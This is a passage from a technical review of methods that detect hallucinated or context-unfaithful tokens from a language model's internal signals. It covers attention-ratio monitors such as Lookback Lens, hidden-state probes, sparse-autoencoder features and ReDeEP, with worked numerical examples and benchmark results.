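The resulting monitor, Intrygue, discounts uncertainty when the copying heads are active. An idle head often parks its attention on one uninformative token, such as a punctuation mark. The "sink rate" of a head is the highest average attention that any single position receives from the tokens of the answer. Intrygue multiplies two quantities:

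score = sink rate of the induction heads × entropy of the answer

For long answers, Intrygue uses the lowest sink rate among the chosen heads and the highest entropy of any token. On RAGTruth's questions, its AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.77, up to 0.06 above MaxProb, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 between runs. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions with very short answers, plain average entropy did about as well as Intrygue (0.83 against 0.82 for Mistral-7B), so the problem Intrygue addresses is more serious on some datasets than on others.

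RAUQ, introduced by Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, uses attention to the immediately preceding token. Asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "falcon" when the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One head that usually attended strongly to the preceding token did so much less at "falcon". RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention of this kind in each layer and computes a confidence for each token:

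confidence = α × probability of the token + (1 − α) × attention to the preceding token × confidence in the preceding token

Suppose α is 0.2, "5" has a probability of 0.30, and "at" has a confidence of 0.80. If the head gives "at" a weight of 0.70, the confidence in "5" is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.51. If the weight drops to 0.20, the confidence is 0.19. This low value also reduces the confidence in "pm", which is only 0.30 even with a probability of 0.99 and an attention weight of 0.70 on "5". This addresses the problem of a model assigning high probabilities to the tokens that follow an early mistake.

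For each middle layer, RAUQ then averages the logarithms of these confidences over the answer, and it reports the highest resulting uncertainty. It added 0.3% to the running time, whereas methods that generate several answers and compare them added more than 400%. It was usually the best or second-best method across twelve datasets, but many of those datasets test knowledge or translation, where outputs are compared with a correct answer rather than a supplied document. For models trained to follow instructions, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9, so the attention term has only a tenth of the weight.

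When Bazarova and colleagues ran RAUQ, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.56 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.35 to 0.45 on CoQA. On CoQA it ranked answers backwards for six models, which suggests a difference in settings or implementation as much as a failure of the idea. Vazhentsev and colleagues had obtained a positive result on CoQA with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. RAUQ and Intrygue give each answer one final score, so these results do not show how well they would find the wrong word within an answer.

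### Lookback Lens

Lookback Lens (2024) is the starting point for most later work on attention and faithfulness. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that a model is more likely to contradict its context when it attends mainly to its own answer. For each head, they compute a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

C is the head's average attention weight per context token, and G is its average weight per token generated so far. The clinic's context, "The Marlow clinic moved to Harbour Street in 2024. It closes at 6 pm on weekdays", has 16 words. Treat each as one token and ignore the rest of the prompt. The model has written "It closes at", and one head gives 0.64 of its attention to the context and 0.36 to those three words. Then:

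C = 0.64 / 16 = 0.04

G = 0.36 / 3 = 0.12

lookback ratio = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25

A head that spread its attention evenly over all 19 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5. This head gives more attention per token to the answer, even though most of its total attention is on the context. The ratio also depends on the answer's length. If the answer were 36 words long and the head still split its attention 0.64 to 0.36, G would be 0.01 and the ratio would be 0.80. A detector may therefore learn a token's position in the answer as well as its reliance on the context.

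At each generation step, the detector computes one ratio for each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads. It averages each head's ratios over a span, or over a sliding window of eight tokens. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the text is faithful. It works like the simple probe described earlier, but takes these 1,024 averages as input instead of a hidden state.

To obtain labelled examples for training, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions using supplied documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct and marked the inconsistent spans. People who checked 70 summaries agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time.

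The main baseline was the same kind of classifier trained on hidden states. The table gives AUROCs on the training task and on the other task. "Marked spans" are pieces of text already divided so that each is entirely consistent or entirely inconsistent. A window counts as inconsistent if any part of it is inconsistent.

| Detector and training task | Marked spans: same task / other task | Eight-token windows: same task / other task |
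|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, questions | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens, summaries | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.66 |
| Hidden states (layer 28), questions | 0.91 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.58 |
| Hidden states (layer 28), summaries | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.59 |

An entailment model, which reads only the text and judges whether the document supports it, scored 0.77 on marked spans in summaries and 0.59 on those in answers to questions. On windows, it scored 0.57 for summaries and 0.62 for answers. Lookback Lens did well with far less training data than the entailment model, which had about 731,000 examples.

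Scoring windows is the realistic test, because nobody marks spans in advance while a model is writing. On windows, Lookback Lens did worse than hidden states on the familiar task and better on the new one, though its score of 0.66 on the new task is modest. The same-task scores may also be too high. Frasca and colleagues divided the same data so that training and test sets shared no text, and scored single tokens instead of windows. Lookback Lens then reached at most 0.72 on questions and 0.74 on summaries, and the layer-28 classifier fell to 0.72 and 0.70. The change from windows to tokens may explain some of the drop, but shared text probably contributed too.

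Chuang and colleagues also applied a detector trained on Llama-2-7B to the 13B version. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600, one per head. On marked spans in answers to questions, the transferred detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.93 for one trained directly on the 13B model. With windows instead of marked spans, the scores were 0.62 and 0.64, close mainly because neither detector worked well. The two models belong to the same family, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

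The detector gives some heads negative weights, so more attention to the context from those heads raises the predicted chance of an error. This complicates the original hypothesis. When transferred from questions to summaries, a detector restricted to the 100 most positive heads scored 0.75, and one restricted to the 100 most negative heads scored 0.74. Using the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave 0.83. A rule that treated all attention to the context as evidence against an error would therefore lose much of the signal. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with itself.

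### Later attention monitors

Later monitors differ in which parts of the attention pattern they keep. *AggTruth* (2025) uses only attention from the answer to the supplied passage. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, make the opposite choice and use only attention within the answer. For each token and head, they compute three numbers:

- the average attention that the token receives from later tokens
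- how evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention over earlier ones

A small transformer processes these numbers, and a further component then labels neighbouring tokens jointly, because errors come in runs. The monitor can only run after the text is written, because it uses the attention each token receives from later tokens. With Llama-3-8B as the reader model, it reached F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56 on RAGTruth's questions, 0.55 on data-to-text writing and 0.43 on summaries. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to mark the errors directly scored 0.60, 0.50 and 0.42 on the same tasks.

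In the same test, Lookback Lens had an F1 of 0.13 on questions and zero on the other two tasks, because it labelled almost every token consistent. These scores understate how well it separates the tokens, because F1 depends on the alarm threshold and a classifier trained on mostly consistent tokens rarely gives any token a high probability of error. When Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, retrained Lookback Lens on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, its AUROCs were 0.85, 0.84 and 0.72. The ratios ranked tokens reasonably well there, so a lower threshold would have caught many more errors.

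Frasca and colleagues replace hand-designed ratios with a learned summary of the whole attention pattern. Their monitor, CHARM, treats tokens as points in a graph. It links each token to every earlier token that receives a weight above 0.05 from at least one head, and it stores the weights from all heads on the link. Each token starts with a vector made from its attention to itself. A small neural network then updates this vector using the vectors of the linked earlier tokens and the weights on the links. After one or more rounds of this message passing, another network turns each vector into a score.

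Without the 0.05 cut-off, the network can approximate the lookback ratios as closely as desired in one round, by adding up attention to the prompt and to the answer separately and then dividing. CHARM can therefore learn the Lookback Lens features, or other patterns if those work better. On the text-disjoint data, its AUROC was 0.75 for both questions and summaries, only 0.01 to 0.03 above a tuned Lookback Lens. The gain in average precision on questions was larger, from 0.34 for Lookback Lens to 0.40 for CHARM. CHARM did not reliably do better on new tasks. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, it scored 0.64 and Lookback Lens scored 0.69; in the other direction, CHARM scored 0.66 and Lookback Lens 0.62.

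The frequency-aware monitor of Qi and colleagues uses information that the lookback ratio throws away: how attention varies from one context word to the next. In its simplest version, the monitor takes each word's attention weight, doubles it and subtracts the weights of the two neighbours. The square root of the sum of the squared results is the "high-frequency energy". Suppose five neighbouring words receive these weights:

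| Attention weights | Total | Energy (three middle words) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| 0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 2.20 |

The lookback ratio is the same in all three cases. Qi and colleagues show a real example from one head, in which a faithful and an inconsistent token had identical lookback ratios but clearly different energies. The last row casts doubt on their interpretation of high energy as a sign of fragmented, unstable reading, because a head that attends only to the "6" in the clinic's page has the highest energy. The detector can still work, because its logistic regression learns for each head whether high energy is a sign of a faithful or an inconsistent token.

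The best version uses a Fourier transform to isolate rapid variation. It raised the average AUROC over four test sets from 0.79 to 0.81 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.80 to 0.82 for Llama-2-13B. For Mistral-7B, the gain was less than 0.01. Transfer between tasks improved a little more. A detector trained on summaries scored 0.82 on questions, compared with 0.77 for Lookback Lens.

Attention monitors are also hard to use with fast inference software such as FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights that these monitors read. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) adapts the software to collect summary statistics as it runs. Some of these add almost no computation, but others need a second pass. The paper tested the statistics in small reader models that check finished answers. The attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations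 of dataset and reader model and never significantly lowered it. More elaborate descriptions of the attention pattern still require a lot of computation. *HalluZig* (2026), which tracks how the shape of the attention graph changes, lists the computation needed for long texts as its main limitation.

### Does attention to the context show that the model uses it?

An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a vector computed from the token's hidden state, so the token's contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. If a head gives the word "the" a weight of 0.8 and its vector has length 0.1, the contribution has length 0.08. If "6" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2, it contributes more, 0.2, with an eighth of the weight. Ogasa and Arase cite a 2020 finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that frequent tokens often combine high weights with short vectors.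 But correcting for vector length changed their own results very little. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.45 on summaries and fell by less than 0.01 on questions.

A head can also attend to a token for reasons unrelated to the token's content. Its attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and in that case the weight often goes to an attention sink, such as the first token of the prompt or a punctuation mark. Suppose a head in this situation in the clinic example gives 0.90 to the first "The", 0.04 to the rest of the context and 0.06 to the answer so far. Its lookback ratio is 0.75, although it gives almost no weight to the opening hours.

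Even when a head reads "6" properly, later layers may favour another answer, as the earlier experiments on conflicting knowledge suggest. Some of the most direct evidence comes from models that describe images. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that in the middle and later layers, invented objects received as much attention on the image as objects that were really there. In *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), the layer with the most attention on the image gave the right answer in only 7.7% of the cases where such a model answered wrongly. Text may differ from images, but the same mechanism connects attention to output in both.

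Several of the text monitors hardly need attention to the context, which is a further reason to doubt that they mainly measure whether the model is using its source. Ogasa and Arase's features ignore attention to the context altogether. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, Qi and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.79 from attention to the answer alone, 0.81 from attention to the context alone, and 0.82 from both. If they did mainly measure use of the source, leaving out attention to the context should have lowered the AUROC much more. The detectors probably pick up several signs of error, including hesitation and a change of topic.

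A detector can be useful without measuring how much the model uses the prompt, provided that its signals mean the same thing on new text and new models. The results in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) give reason to check this each time. The paper studied questions without supplied documents, so its results concern factual errors. When Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered wrongly, their attention was more spread out than usual. When Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B answered wrongly, the spread changed little, but tokens attended more to themselves in most heads. A fixed rule based on diffuse attention would therefore suit only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B among these four models.

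One remedy is to measure each token's influence on the output instead of its attention weight, but this does not necessarily improve detection. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in RAUQ with scores from integrated gradients, a standard method for estimating influence, performance fell by 0.4% on average. *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* traces the contribution of every context token through all the layers, on the grounds that monitors that inspect only a few layers miss how the evidence spreads through the model.

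## Can a classifier read inconsistency from hidden states?

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what the model computes from them. The hidden state contains more information, because every attention head and feed-forward layer up to that point adds its output to it. But its several thousand numbers are unlabelled, so a probe has to learn from examples which combinations accompany an error.

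### Building a probe

The designer first collects answers to prompts that contain a context. Ideally, the model that the probe will monitor writes these answers. Random sampling helps because it produces more errors to learn from. Annotators then mark the inconsistent spans, which gives each token a label y of 1 if it is inconsistent and 0 otherwise.

The designer then runs each prompt and answer through the model again and saves each answer token's hidden state after a chosen layer. This is called forced decoding, since the model processes a fixed text instead of picking its own tokens. In Llama-2-7B, each saved state has 4,096 numbers. For the answer "It closes at 5", most probes pair the label of "5" with the state of "5" itself, which exists only after the model has picked that token. *TruthPrInt* (2025), a detector for models that describe pictures, instead uses the state of the preceding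 token, here "at", from which the model predicts "5".

A linear probe scores each hidden state h with the formula introduced earlier:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and that w is (2, −1) and b is −1. If the state of "5" is (1.5, 0.5), then w · h + b is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. If the state of "at" is (0.2, 0.8), the sum is −1.4 and the score is 0.20. Training adjusts w and b to make this loss as small as possible:

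loss = − sum over tokens of [k × y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

With k = 1, the "5" adds 0.20 to the loss. It would have added 1.6 if the probe had scored it 0.20. The weight k matters because inconsistent tokens are rare. In RAGTruth, only 5.6% of tokens are inconsistent, so a probe can get a fairly low loss by giving every token a low score. Setting k to 944/56, or about 17, gives the two classes equal total weight. Repeating the rare examples in the training data has a similar effect.

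The weighting inflates the scores. If a token's real chance of being inconsistent is r, an ideal weighted probe gives it a score of kr / (kr + 1 − r). With k at 17, a token of average risk scores 0.50, and a token that scores 0.82 has only about a 21% chance of being inconsistent. A score of 0.5 therefore isn't necessarily a sensible alarm threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold using answers kept out of training, for example by taking the one with the best F1 or the one that wrongly flags 10% of consistent tokens.

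A linear probe weights each number in the hidden state separately and adds the results, while a small neural network can also respond to combinations of numbers. *Neural Probe–Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such networks detect errors much better than linear probes. The standard baseline network is SAPLMA, from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), which passes a hidden state through three small layers to a single output. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements without any context, but other researchers have since trained the same architecture to detect unfaithful text.

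Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, trained a network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to classify whole sentences from the hidden state of the last token. Accuracy was mostly between 60% and 75% on test sets where guessing would give 50%. In half of the balanced data, the supplied passages did not contain the answer. With separate networks for answerable and unanswerable questions, accuracy for Llama-2-7B's last layer rose from 60% to 78% and 87% respectively. For Mistral-7B, the network for unanswerable questions reached 100%, but it mostly just had to tell "I don't know" from any other reply. A high score on a dataset with many unanswerable questions may therefore be weak evidence that a probe would catch the "5" in the clinic answer.

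### Probes on summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) did the founding study for tasks with a supplied context, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given sentence of knowledge, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. In one conversation, the given sentence defined a "turkey" in bowling as three consecutive strikes, but the model wrote that it takes four. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make the output consistent with the prompt, and a token counted as inconsistent if at least two of them marked it.

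The study compared three designs:

- The linear probe reads only the current token's hidden state.
- The pooling probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states of all answer tokens so far. The weight of token j is exp(q · h_j) divided by the sum of the same quantity over those tokens, and training sets the vector q along with w.
- The ensemble trains a separate probe on the attention output and the feed-forward output of every layer. A logistic regression then combines their scores.

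The table gives F1 scores for the ensemble of pooling probes. The "tuned coin" flags text at random, at the rate that gives the best F1. The expert was a professional annotator who had studied the training data but had not helped make the labels.

| | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated answers | 4,684 | 924 | 4,998 |
| Share with an inconsistency | 28% | 70% | 54% |
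| Whole answers: tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Whole answers: average log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Whole answers: expert | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Whole answers: probes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Spans: tuned coin | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Spans: expert | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Spans: probes | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The probes beat the expert on whole answers in all three tasks. On spans, they did better in one task, slightly worse in another and equally well in the third. The study's labels are one reason these results don't show that the probes understand the documents better than a person does.

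The annotators agreed only moderately on which summaries contained an error (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.39), and a probe trained on thousands of their labels can learn their habits as well as what an inconsistency is. The expert also had to check each summary against a long article. In dialogue, flipping a coin gets a span score of 0.75, which leaves little room for any method to improve on it.

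Probes reached 95% of their best score by layer 4 of 40 and generally peaked between layers 10 and 20, although for summaries the score rose again towards the last layer. Feed-forward outputs were slightly more informative than attention outputs. Combining all the layers raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the best single layer, so different layers seem to carry much the same information.

CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether artificial errors could replace natural ones, which are expensive to annotate. For dialogue and restaurants, they kept a human-written response and altered the context so that it no longer supported the response. For instance, removing the attribute "pub" from a record leaves a description of the place as a pub unsupported. For summaries, they used an existing dataset of human-written summaries that people had edited to introduce errors. The table gives F1 on whole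 answers.

| Training errors → test errors | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural → natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Artificial → artificial | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Artificial → natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural → artificial | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Artificial errors were the easiest to detect, but probes trained on them did much worse on natural errors. On restaurant descriptions, they scored 0.71, the same as the tuned coin. A plausible reason is that the model generated the natural errors itself but would have given the artificial ones a low probability. A probe trained on artificial errors could learn to recognise low-probability text, which would not help much in detecting a "5" that the model predicted as a likely continuation.

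A probe can also use hidden states from a model other than the one that generated the text. When Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B processed the 13B model's answers, probes on their hidden states did about as well as probes on the 13B model's own.

### Sparse autoencoders and RAGLens

The weights of an ordinary probe reveal little about what it has detected, because one number in a hidden state often helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the state as a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given token:

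z = keep the largest entries of (E · h + c), and set the rest to zero

h ≈ D · z + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors c and d so that the few remaining features reconstruct h as closely as possible. It uses ordinary text without error labels. Many of the resulting features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a date or a kind of place.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built the detector RAGLens on such features. For Llama-2-7B, they used an autoencoder with 131,072 features, of which 192 are active at a time. RAGLens needs labels only for whole answers, and it works in three steps:

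1. For each feature, it takes the highest value that the feature reaches anywhere in the answer. A feature that responds only to "5" therefore still counts in a long answer.
2. It keeps the 1,000 features whose highest values have the most mutual information with the labels, meaning that they reduce uncertainty about the label the most.
3. It fits a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve f for each feature and adds up the results:

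log-odds of an inconsistency = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

RAGLens scores an answer by adding up the contributions of individual features, so a user can see which features raised the score. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.84 for answers by Llama-2-7B and 0.90 for answers by Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for SAPLMA.

The autoencoder probably accounts for little of that advantage. When Xiong and colleagues put raw hidden states through the same selection and additive model, the raw states did about as well as the autoencoder's features if many dimensions were kept, but worse if only a few were. Using the whole answer mattered more. With features from the last token alone, the AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.75 on summaries and from 0.88 to 0.81 on questions. The autoencoder's main benefit is that it concentrates the signal in a few features that people can inspect. GPT-5 wrote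 the descriptions below from examples of text where each feature was active.

| Model | Description of the feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | unsupported numbers and times | "at the age of 34", with no age in the context |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prominent words that the context supports (lowers the score) | "could be arrested on the spot", as in the context |
| Llama-2-13B | claims about amenities, especially outdoor seating | "offers outdoor seating", with none in the record |
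| Llama-3.2-1B | invented or overstated details | a professorship that the source does not mention |

Some features do seem to respond to a conflict with the context. In one answer, Llama gave 245–250°F as the temperature of candy at the "soft ball" stage, but the passage gave that range for the "firm ball" stage. A feature for unsupported numbers was strongly active. It became much less active when Xiong and colleagues edited the passage to agree with the answer, and also when they removed the passages. A feature that responded to any doubtful number should have stayed active without the passages. The evidence is a few selected examples, though, and the feature for outdoor seating may partly respond to the topic itself, which models often get wrong in RAGTruth's restaurant records.

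The feature for unsupported numbers and times becomes active at "of" in "at the age of", before the model writes a number. When Xiong and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model continued with "25", and when they raised it to 20, the model wrote "an unspecified age". The feature therefore seems to be a warning of the error rather than a cause of it.

The descriptions are readable but imperfect. Given only the description of that same feature, GPT-5 predicted how active the feature would be in 24 new examples, and its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the real values. Other features have vaguer descriptions or respond to several unrelated things. Features can also peak before or after the wrong word, so the token RAGLens highlights is not always the one that needs correcting.

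### Probes trained to detect false statements

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained token-level probes for factuality instead of faithfulness. They asked models for long, detailed answers without supplying a document. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out entities such as names, dates and citations, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported or not. Entities with too little evidence counted as fabricated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

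The probe is linear and reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The first term in its loss is the token-by-token loss described earlier, with tokens inside any entity weighted ten times as heavily as others. The second term uses only the highest score within each entity. If "free parking" is fabricated and the probe gives "free" 0.3 and "parking" 0.9, the first term penalises the low score on "free", but the second is already small. Training gradually shifts from the first term to the second, so that the probe can rely on the most informative token.

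For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Adding low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices inside the model's layers, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The adapters reshape the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. With the adapters, the probe caught 72% of the fabricated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. These scores cover only entities, so they are not directly comparable with token-level scores on RAGTruth.

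A probe of this kind learns from different labels than a faithfulness monitor would. In the earlier example, the model silently corrects the clinic's page, writing 2023, the true year of the move, where the page has 2024. A web search would confirm "2023", so training would teach the probe to give such tokens a low score. If the model remembers the year well from training, its hidden state may also resemble the state behind any other well-known fact. The probe could then miss the errors that occur when parametric knowledge overrides the context. It could also flag a faithful "6 pm" if the clinic has changed its hours since the page was written. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that they did not target contradictions of source material.

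It is less clear how far the two kinds of probe overlap in practice. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B's hidden states. The classifier trained on factual errors had an accuracy of 0.76 on factual errors but 0.52 on unfaithful news summaries. The one trained on unfaithful summaries had an accuracy of 0.74 on summaries and 0.53 on factual errors. The datasets also differ in format and length, which may explain part of the drop.

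*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer. Probes trained on simple true and false statements could also distinguish right from wrong answers about a supplied passage, and accurate from inaccurate summaries. But an answer that a passage supports is usually also true, so a probe could succeed on these questions without using the passage. The accurate and inaccurate summaries also came from different collections. The study did not include true statements that the context contradicts, which a decisive test would need.

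A factuality probe may be somewhat sensitive to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes' scores shift when the preceding text supports or contradicts a statement. This could help a factuality probe detect that "2023" conflicts with the clinic's page. However, the scores also shifted in response to text that should have made no difference.

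### When the context is a picture

The same approach works for models that answer questions about images. These models divide a picture into patches and represent each patch as a vector, which attention heads can process just as they do a text token. Here, a token is inconsistent if it describes something the picture does not show.

*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) extends the graph approach of CHARM, the attention monitor described earlier, to pictures. The points in its graph are the answer tokens, plus the picture patches and question tokens that receive the most attention from the answer. Each point carries its hidden state, and the links are the strongest attention weights. Three kinds of small network update the points in turn: one passes information along the links, one compares patches across the picture, and one processes the answer tokens in order. A final linear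 layer scores each answer token.

On POPE, a test of whether objects mentioned by a model are in the picture, UniProbe had an F1 of 0.63, against 0.41 for the best earlier method. A version that reads only the tokens written so far can reject a flagged token and make the model choose another. This reduced invented objects by up to 55% and took 6% longer than ordinary generation. Samuel and colleagues also retrained the detector on captions written by the model it would monitor, because the available training data came from other models. CH-Wang and colleagues' results with artificial errors suggest why this could matter.

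Probes seem to work better when they also read the hidden states of the context. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) first trained probes only on the states of answer tokens, then improved them greatly by adding a compressed version of the states at the image positions. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used the states before the answer begins to predict whether a model would hallucinate, with an AUROC of up to 0.93. Such a probe can flag a risky question but cannot identify which word will be wrong.

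*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a word's position in an image caption was by itself a competitive predictor of whether the word was hallucinated, and that many detectors based on internal states partly relied on position. In a setting where position did not reliably predict hallucination, the detectors that depended on it performed at nearly chance level.

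## Can a monitor separate what came from the prompt from what came from memory?

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the labelled errors from other text, which may be a word's position or topic. Another family of monitors starts from a theory of the error. It assumes that a model goes wrong because it relies on parametric knowledge ("memory" for short) where it should rely on the document, and it tries to measure the two kinds of reliance separately for each token. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, write the shared idea as a subtraction:

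suspicion = memory reliance − context reliance

Some invented values for the clinic example show how this works.

| Token | Memory reliance | Context reliance | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6", which the model reads from the page | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| "2023", which the model recalls although the page has 2024 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "6", which the model both reads and recalls | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
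| "free parking", a guess based on neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The subtraction works well for the first two rows. In the last two, it gives a well-supported token and a guess the same score.

### ReDeEP

The monitor that made this approach popular comes from Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*. They measure context reliance through attention heads. For each head, they take the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights and average the final-layer hidden states of those tokens. They then compare the average with the final-layer state of the current token:

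external context score = cosine(state of the current token, average state of the attended tokens)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a head attends to "6" and the model writes "6", the score should be high. It could also be fairly high if the model writes "5", because two closing times probably have similar hidden states.

For memory reliance, they measure how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. They multiply the hidden states just before and just after the layer by the unembedding matrix, which gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, P and Q. The parametric knowledge score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

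JSD = ½ × sum of P log(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed 0.69. Suppose that before a layer "6" has a probability of 0.7 and "5" has 0.3, and that the layer swaps these probabilities. The score is 0.08, and it would be the same if the layer had moved the prediction from "5" to "6". The score therefore measures only the size of the change, and treating it as a sign of memory assumes that feed-forward layers mainly add stored knowledge.

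A token's final score is a weighted sum of parametric knowledge scores over selected layers, minus a weighted sum of external context scores over selected heads.

The evidence for the two measures comes from Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth. In 1,006 of 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher for answers without an error than for answers with one. These heads are not independent evidence, because every head's score uses the same state of the current token. If an answer closely resembles the document, nearly all the scores will rise together, whatever the individual heads do. Parametric knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for answers with an error.

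Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model. For the 32 heads that most tend to copy tokens, they replaced the attention scores with random numbers, and did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers as a control. Separately, they multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers most associated with errors by ten, with neighbouring layers as the control. Both interventions lowered the probability of faithful answers much more than their controls did, so these components matter for producing such answers. But a tenfold increase is far outside a model's normal operation. They also did not measure whether the model became more likely to contradict the document, so it may just have become worse at writing.

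For answers with an error, the researchers found the passage of the document that received the most attention while the model wrote the inconsistent span. GPT-4o judged this passage to be the relevant one in 77.5% of cases, which suggests that the information is often lost after the model attends to the right place. The researchers suggest that other heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, though they did not test this.

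When the token version of ReDeEP was used to classify whole answers in RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.73 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. The external context score alone did nearly as well, at 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73, and the parametric knowledge score alone reached 0.70, 0.72 and 0.61.

The settings varied a lot between models. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers used one head and ten feed-forward layers. For Llama-3-8B, they used three heads and 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, which is hard to square with the idea that a few late layers inject too much memory. (The same score also triggers AARF, a method for correcting the text as the model writes it.)

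### Does a busy feed-forward layer mean that the model is using memory?

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed both scores for a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about company financial reports. Both scores correlated with errors in the expected direction. However, the heads with the most informative context scores were no longer the ones that tend to copy, so the researchers gave a classifier the scores from all heads and layers and let it select among them.

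Their classifier worked about as well on answers by GPT-4.1 mini as on Qwen3-0.6B's own, with an F1 of 0.75 in both cases. This is useful in practice, but it makes the signals harder to interpret. When Qwen3-0.6B reads an answer by GPT-4.1 mini, its feed-forward layers reflect how it processes the document and the answer together, not how much GPT-4.1 mini relied on memory. A good score for a reader model is therefore evidence that the signals track inconsistency, but much weaker evidence that they measure the generator's use of memory.

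*FACTUM* (2026) found the opposite relationship between memory and error. It studied answers with citations, where the error is citing a source that does not support the claim. Correct citations consistently went with a stronger contribution from the feed-forward layers. *FACTUM* concludes that this contribution helps when it works together with what the attention heads retrieve. A model needs its stored knowledge to interpret a document, for example to work out that "shuts at six" answers a question about closing times, so a large feed-forward contribution is not in itself a sign of error.

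### DarkLens

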